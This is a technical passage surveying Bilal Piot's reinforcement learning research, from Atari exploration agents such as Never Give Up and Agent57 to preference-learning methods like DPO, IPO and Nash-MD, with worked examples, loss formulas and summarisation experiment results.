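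The researchers then tested the method in six games with parts removed. Without any demonstrations, the agent did far worse where rewards were rare. Without the large-margin loss, it did about as well as before, which Pohlen and colleagues think is because the loss covered only one episode per game. The human data helped mostly by exposing the agent to rewards that it hadn't found by itself, which it then learned from through ordinary reinforcement learning rather than imitation.

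### Hard games without human data

If demonstrations mainly help an agent find rewards, better exploration might replace them. Piot next worked on this as a co-author of *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020), which gives an agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The agent compares each situation with those it has met in the same episode, and the bonus shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of similar ones. The count resets each episode, so the agent keeps returning to places it knows and can explore beyond them. A second factor increases the bonus for situations that are new across all of training.

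One network learns 32 policies, which range from playing only for points to exploring heavily. In Pitfall, the agent learned to cross 14 rooms before receiving its first reward. It averaged 8,400 points, more than twice Ape-X DQfD's score, and was the first agent to score above zero there without demonstrations or other special help.

*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) improved this agent mainly by using separate networks to predict game points and exploration bonuses, and by adding a mechanism that learns which of the 32 policies to use at each stage of training. Agent57 became the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the standard human benchmark in all 57 Atari games. MuZero, another DeepMind agent, had a higher average score but beat the benchmark in only 51 games. Piot was one of four authors who contributed equally to Agent57.

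Agents that learned without human data needed an enormous amount of play. Agent57 passed the benchmark in 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion for the last one, *Skiing*. Later agents learned faster. In *Alien*, MEME, the agent from *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), had 41,049 points after 200 million frames, while Agent57 had only 3,094 after a billion.

Agent57 used no demonstrations but kept the compressed Q values from *Observe and Look Further*. *BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) took exploration beyond Atari, with an agent that receives a bonus when it fails to predict what it will observe next. The agent solved most of eight tasks in simulated 3D worlds on which earlier agents had made significant progress only with human demonstrations. Piot, Azar, Munos and Valko all co-wrote the paper, a year before their first papers on human preferences.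 Those papers deal with language models, for which there is usually no game score to discover through exploration.

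## Learning from human comparisons without a scalar reward: IPO and Nash learning

RLHF has no game score to use as a reward, so it estimates a reward from human comparisons. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) introduced IPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, where they point out that RLHF relies on two approximations. It replaces comparisons between pairs of responses with a separate score for each response. It also relies on the reward model to score responses unlike those in its training data, because the policy generates new ones as it learns.

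### DPO: no separate reward model

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and others at Stanford introduced in 2023, avoids the need for a reward model that generalises to new responses. It uses the fact that the best policy for the RLHF objective has a known formula. If τ is the weight of the KL penalty (β in the first section), then

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ)

This can be solved for the reward, which equals τ · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and minimises the average of

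−log σ(τ · h), where h = log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

The quantity h measures how far training has shifted the policy towards the winning response. If the reference policy gives both responses the same probability and the new policy makes the winner twice as likely as the loser, h is log 2, or about 0.69.

DPO therefore trains the policy on a fixed set of comparisons, much as one would train a classifier. But it still uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every response has a single score.

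### IPO: what happens when everyone agrees

Azar and colleagues wrote down a more general objective to show what this assumption does:

E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y comes from the policy in training and y′ from μ, the policy that wrote the responses in the dataset. The probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′ is p(y ≻ y′), and Ψ can be any function that never decreases. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO both correspond to the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)). Raising a preference from 98% to 99% then adds 0.70 to Ψ, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds 0.41, and Ψ is infinite at 100%.

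IPO uses the identity function, Ψ(q) = q, so the same two improvements count as 0.01 and 0.10. No preference can be worth more than 1, and the KL penalty always has some effect.

Suppose there are only two responses, y₁ and y₂. The reference policy and μ both choose each response half the time, and everybody prefers y₁. The Bradley–Terry model can produce a 100% preference only if the difference in scores is infinite. That difference outweighs any finite penalty, so DPO's best policy always chooses y₁, whatever the value of τ.

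For IPO, what counts is how often a response wins against one drawn from μ. Half the time y₁ meets y₂ and wins, and half the time it meets itself, which counts as half a win. Its win rate is therefore 3/4, and that of y₂ is 1/4. The best policy chooses y₁ with probability

e^(0.75/τ) / (e^(0.75/τ) + e^(0.25/τ)) = 1/(1 + e^(−1/(2τ)))

This is 0.51 for τ = 10, 0.62 for τ = 1 and 0.99 for τ = 0.1, so a larger τ keeps the policy closer to the reference.

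Real people rarely agree completely, but small datasets can make it look as if they do. If 80% of people prefer y₁, three raters will all choose it about half the time. A language model can write so many responses that most appear in very few comparisons. Azar and colleagues think this problem affects RLHF less in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. DPO doesn't have this protection because it has no reward model.

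IPO learns from the same data as DPO but minimises the average of

(h − 1/(2τ))²

DPO's loss keeps falling as h grows, whereas IPO's loss rises again once h passes its target. With τ = 1, the target is 0.5, which gives y₁ the same 62% as before. If a fifth of the raters choose y₂ instead, the target for their comparisons is −0.5. The average loss is then lowest at h = 0.3, which gives y₁ 57%.

The paper's experiments use three or four abstract responses and no language model. In one experiment, the data contain one comparison for each pair of three responses, and the results form a consistent ranking. DPO learned to always choose the top response for every τ tested, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when τ was large.

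### When preferences form a cycle

IPO doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model, but it still ranks responses by a single number. Azar and colleagues note that RLHF could optimise the same objective if each response's reward were its average win rate against responses sampled from μ. This win rate therefore depends on the choice of μ.

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. Which response looks best depends on the mix of opponents:

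| Opponents (A / B / C) | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 20% / 20% | 50% | 42% | 58% |
| 20% / 60% / 20% | 58% | 50% | 42% |
| One third each | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With the first mix, a developer would train the policy to answer with C, but a rival policy that always answers with B would beat it 70% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model has the same weakness. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that the model's scores reproduce each response's average win rate against the policy that generated the training data. If real preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the scores change with that policy.

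Such cycles can arise even when each person's preferences are consistent. If one person ranks the responses A > B > C, another B > C > A and a third C > A > B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A.

### Nash learning: preference as a game

Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a *preference model*, which reads a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a person prefers the first. They then treat the choice of a policy as a game between two players. Each player picks a policy, and its payoff is the probability that people prefer its responses to the other player's. The aim is to find

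π* = argmax_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

When both players use this policy, they are at a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither can gain by switching. Because the game is the same for both players, π* wins at least half the time against any opponent. In the cycle above, it chooses each response a third of the time, whatever data was used to train the preference model, as long as that model is accurate. Adding a KL penalty for both players moves the equilibrium towards the reference policy and guarantees that it is unique.

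Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium also represents a divided public better. In their example, three groups of almost equal size have conflicting preferences. A tiny change in the size of one group can make RLHF without a KL penalty switch from always giving one answer to always giving another, while the equilibrium changes only slightly. This is an advantage if the developer doesn't know the exact size of each group. But each user still receives one answer drawn at random, which may not be the one their group prefers.

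The two objectives can differ even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, because a higher average score doesn't always mean more wins. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 0, log 9 and log 2, and the policy must choose A exactly twice as often as B. Choosing A two thirds of the time and B one third gives an average score of 0.73. Always choosing C gives 0.69, yet people prefer C to the mixture 50.5% of the time.

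### The Nash-MD update

To find the equilibrium, the paper introduces an algorithm called Nash-MD (for "mirror descent"). Each step has two parts, where η is the step size:

- Mix the current policy with the reference policy: π_mix(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ)
- Make responses that do well against this mixture more likely: π_new(y) ∝ π_mix(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_mix))

In the same cycle, a current policy of 60/20/20, a uniform reference policy, η = 1 and τ = 0.1 give a mixture of about 57/21/21. Against this mixture, A wins 50% of the time, B 43% and C 57%. The new policy is about 57/20/23, so A has become less likely and C more likely. If the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, the policy converges to one third each.

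Munos and colleagues prove that after T steps, the KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). For τ = 0.1, this bound falls to 0.01 after about 80,000 steps. The guarantee applies to the latest policy. In many older algorithms, only the average of all past policies converges, and storing many copies of a large language model would take a lot of storage space.

For language models, the researchers had to simplify the algorithm in two ways that the convergence proof does not cover. Computing the mixture over all possible responses is infeasible, so they mix the two policies' predictions one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They also take a single gradient step where the exact algorithm solves an optimisation problem.

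### The summarisation experiment

The researchers tested this version on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a reward model and a preference model, each with 3 billion parameters, on the same 92,820 human comparisons. The preference model agreed with human raters on about 78% of the test data, compared with about 76% for the reward model. They then trained smaller models for 10,000 steps to write summaries, all starting from a model that had learned from human-written summaries.

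A larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, judged the results, with 2,000 samples for each pair of policies. The RLHF model beat the starting model 99% of the time, so it was a strong opponent. The Nash models differed in how much of the reference policy they mixed into their training opponent:

| Weight of the reference policy in the opponent | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% |
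| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (reference policy only) | 14.8% |

Mixing a small share of the reference policy into the opponent gave the best results. Training only against the reference policy did much worse, perhaps because the model learned to exploit the preference model's errors in comparisons with that one opponent.

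The evidence that Nash learning beats RLHF is weaker. The results for weights of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.375 fall and then rise by more than the margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points, so chance differences between training runs may have played a part. The judge was also a language model, not a person. Munos and colleagues say they wanted to show that the method works in practice, not that it is superior.

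### Online IPO finds the same equilibrium

In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), Calandriello, Guo and colleagues found a close connection between IPO and Nash-MD, even though IPO learns from a fixed dataset and Nash-MD from a game. Piot is the paper's last author.

The original IPO looks for the best policy against μ. *Online IPO* instead draws both responses from the current policy and has a preference model compare them. The policy therefore competes against itself, and training can only settle at a policy that is the best reply to itself, which is the Nash equilibrium of the game with the KL penalty. Calandriello and colleagues also prove that the average update of online IPO points in the same direction as that of self-play, which is Nash-MD without the reference policy mixed in. IPO-MD, the IPO variant that does mix in the reference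 policy, has the same stationary points as Nash-MD but takes different steps to reach them.

One practical difference is that online IPO adjusts the probabilities of both responses after each comparison, which can make its updates less noisy. In a new summarisation test with PaLM 2 as the judge, it beat Nash-MD 62% of the time, online DPO 61% and RLHF 79%. IPO-MD did about as well. The comparison with RLHF favoured the other methods, because the researchers fixed the RLHF model after 10,000 steps, then trained the others for up to 30,000 steps and selected the versions that did best against it. The summarising models had only 770 million parameters, and the researchers left conversational models with more than 100 billion for future work.

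Online IPO also brings back one of the approximations that the original IPO avoided, since a learned model again has to judge new responses:

| Method | Assumes Bradley–Terry scores | Needs a model to judge new responses |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Yes | Yes, a reward model |
| DPO | Yes | No |
| Original IPO | No | No |
| Nash-MD and online IPO | No | Yes, a preference model |

Piot also worked on two extensions in 2024. A paper by Lior Shani and colleagues extends preference learning to multi-turn conversations, with an algorithm that converges to the equilibrium of a game with a KL penalty. Another, by Abbas Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, gives a method for learning from responses that people have marked as good or bad, without needing paired comparisons.

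### The case for keeping a reward model

In early 2025, the developers of the most capable models still almost always trained a reward model first, according to *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025), which cites the reports on GPT-4 and Llama 3 among others. This is puzzling, because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO produce the same policy under idealised conditions, mainly that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards.

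Training a separate reward model first helped in practice. The researchers trained a reward model and a DPO policy on the same comparisons of Reddit post summaries, starting from the same model. They then generated 25 summaries of each post with a policy, used the reward model to pick the best and the worst, and ran DPO on these new pairs. With GPT-4o as the judge, this gave a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher than DPO on the original comparisons, for every amount of data they tried, and training DPO for more passes over the original data didn't make up the difference.

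Their explanation is that good summaries are easier to recognise than to write. A simple reward can have a very complicated optimal policy, so learning the reward first narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. If this is right, the advantage should disappear when writing is as easy as judging. The advantage shrank to about one point when the summaries had only two words. It vanished when quality was measured by overlap with a particular human-written summary, since a model that has learned this summary can copy it. Both tests support the explanation, though Swamy and colleagues can't rule out that other factors contribute.

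Swamy and colleagues point out that the same argument has long supported IRL over copying. It also fits the 2013 experiments by Piot, Geist and Pietquin, in which estimating a reward helped when rewards were sparse but not when every action had its own random reward.

However, it is an argument for training a separate judge, which doesn't have to give each response a score. Swamy and colleagues accept that disagreements between raters can produce cycles that no Bradley–Terry model can represent, and suggest research on models that compare responses in pairs. Nash learning already uses such a model, so their results count against DPO and the original IPO much more than against Nash learning.

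### DPO as inverse reinforcement learning

DPO has a close mathematical parallel in the Supélec work. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. They show that the numbers from which a language model calculates the probabilities of the next token are optimal Q values for some reward. To find this reward, they rearrange the Bellman equation:

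r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′) − τ · log π_ref(a|s)

This is a variant of the inverse Bellman equation that Piot and his co-authors used. V(s′) is a smoothed version of the highest Q value in the next state. The equation has no discount factor, and it doesn't average over possible next states because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same result. The last term comes from the KL penalty.

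DPO's implicit reward for a token, τ · log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)), then equals r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s). Summed over a whole response, the V terms cancel except for the one at the start, which is the same for both responses in a comparison. DPO can therefore learn which response is better without determining a unique reward for each token. Similarly, in IRL, many rewards can explain the same demonstrations.

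The token rewards can still be informative. Rafailov and colleagues illustrated this, without testing it systematically, by changing a correct summary of a post about a job offer. They raised the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and turned an entry-level job into a management position. Both errors stood out in the implicit rewards, although the training data contained only judgements of whole summaries.

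SLiC, which also trains a policy directly on comparisons, resembles RCAL and DQfD in a similar way. The version that Calandriello and colleagues tested uses the loss max(0, 1 − τh). The large-margin loss in RCAL and DQfD has the same form when there are only two actions and the margin is 1, with the expert's action in place of the winning response.

The link between DPO and Piot's early work is mainly formal, and these parallels don't show that the later methods came from the earlier ones. Rafailov and colleagues credit IQ-Learn, an imitation learning method from 2021, with the first use of this kind of relationship between rewards and Q values, but Klein, Piot and colleagues had already used a version of it in 2013. Geist co-authored IQ-Learn, so there may be an indirect connection.

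The IPO and Nash papers don't cite the Supélec papers on imitation or IRL either. Both cite a 2019 paper by Geist, Bruno Scherrer and Pietquin on reinforcement learning with penalties such as KL, and the Nash paper includes thanks to Pietquin for "motivating discussions". The group's influence is therefore easier to see in how the papers treat the KL penalty than in how they use human data.

Game theory is a more obvious source for Nash learning. Piot's papers with Pérolat from 2015 to 2018 were about *Markov games*, in which several players' actions together determine the rewards and the next state. One of them, from 2017, was about learning a Nash equilibrium from a fixed set of recorded play. The Nash paper doesn't cite these papers, but it does cite later work on Stratego by Pérolat, Piot, Munos and others. Its convergence proof also uses a result from a 2020 paper by Munos, Pérolat,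 Azar and others on games with hidden information.
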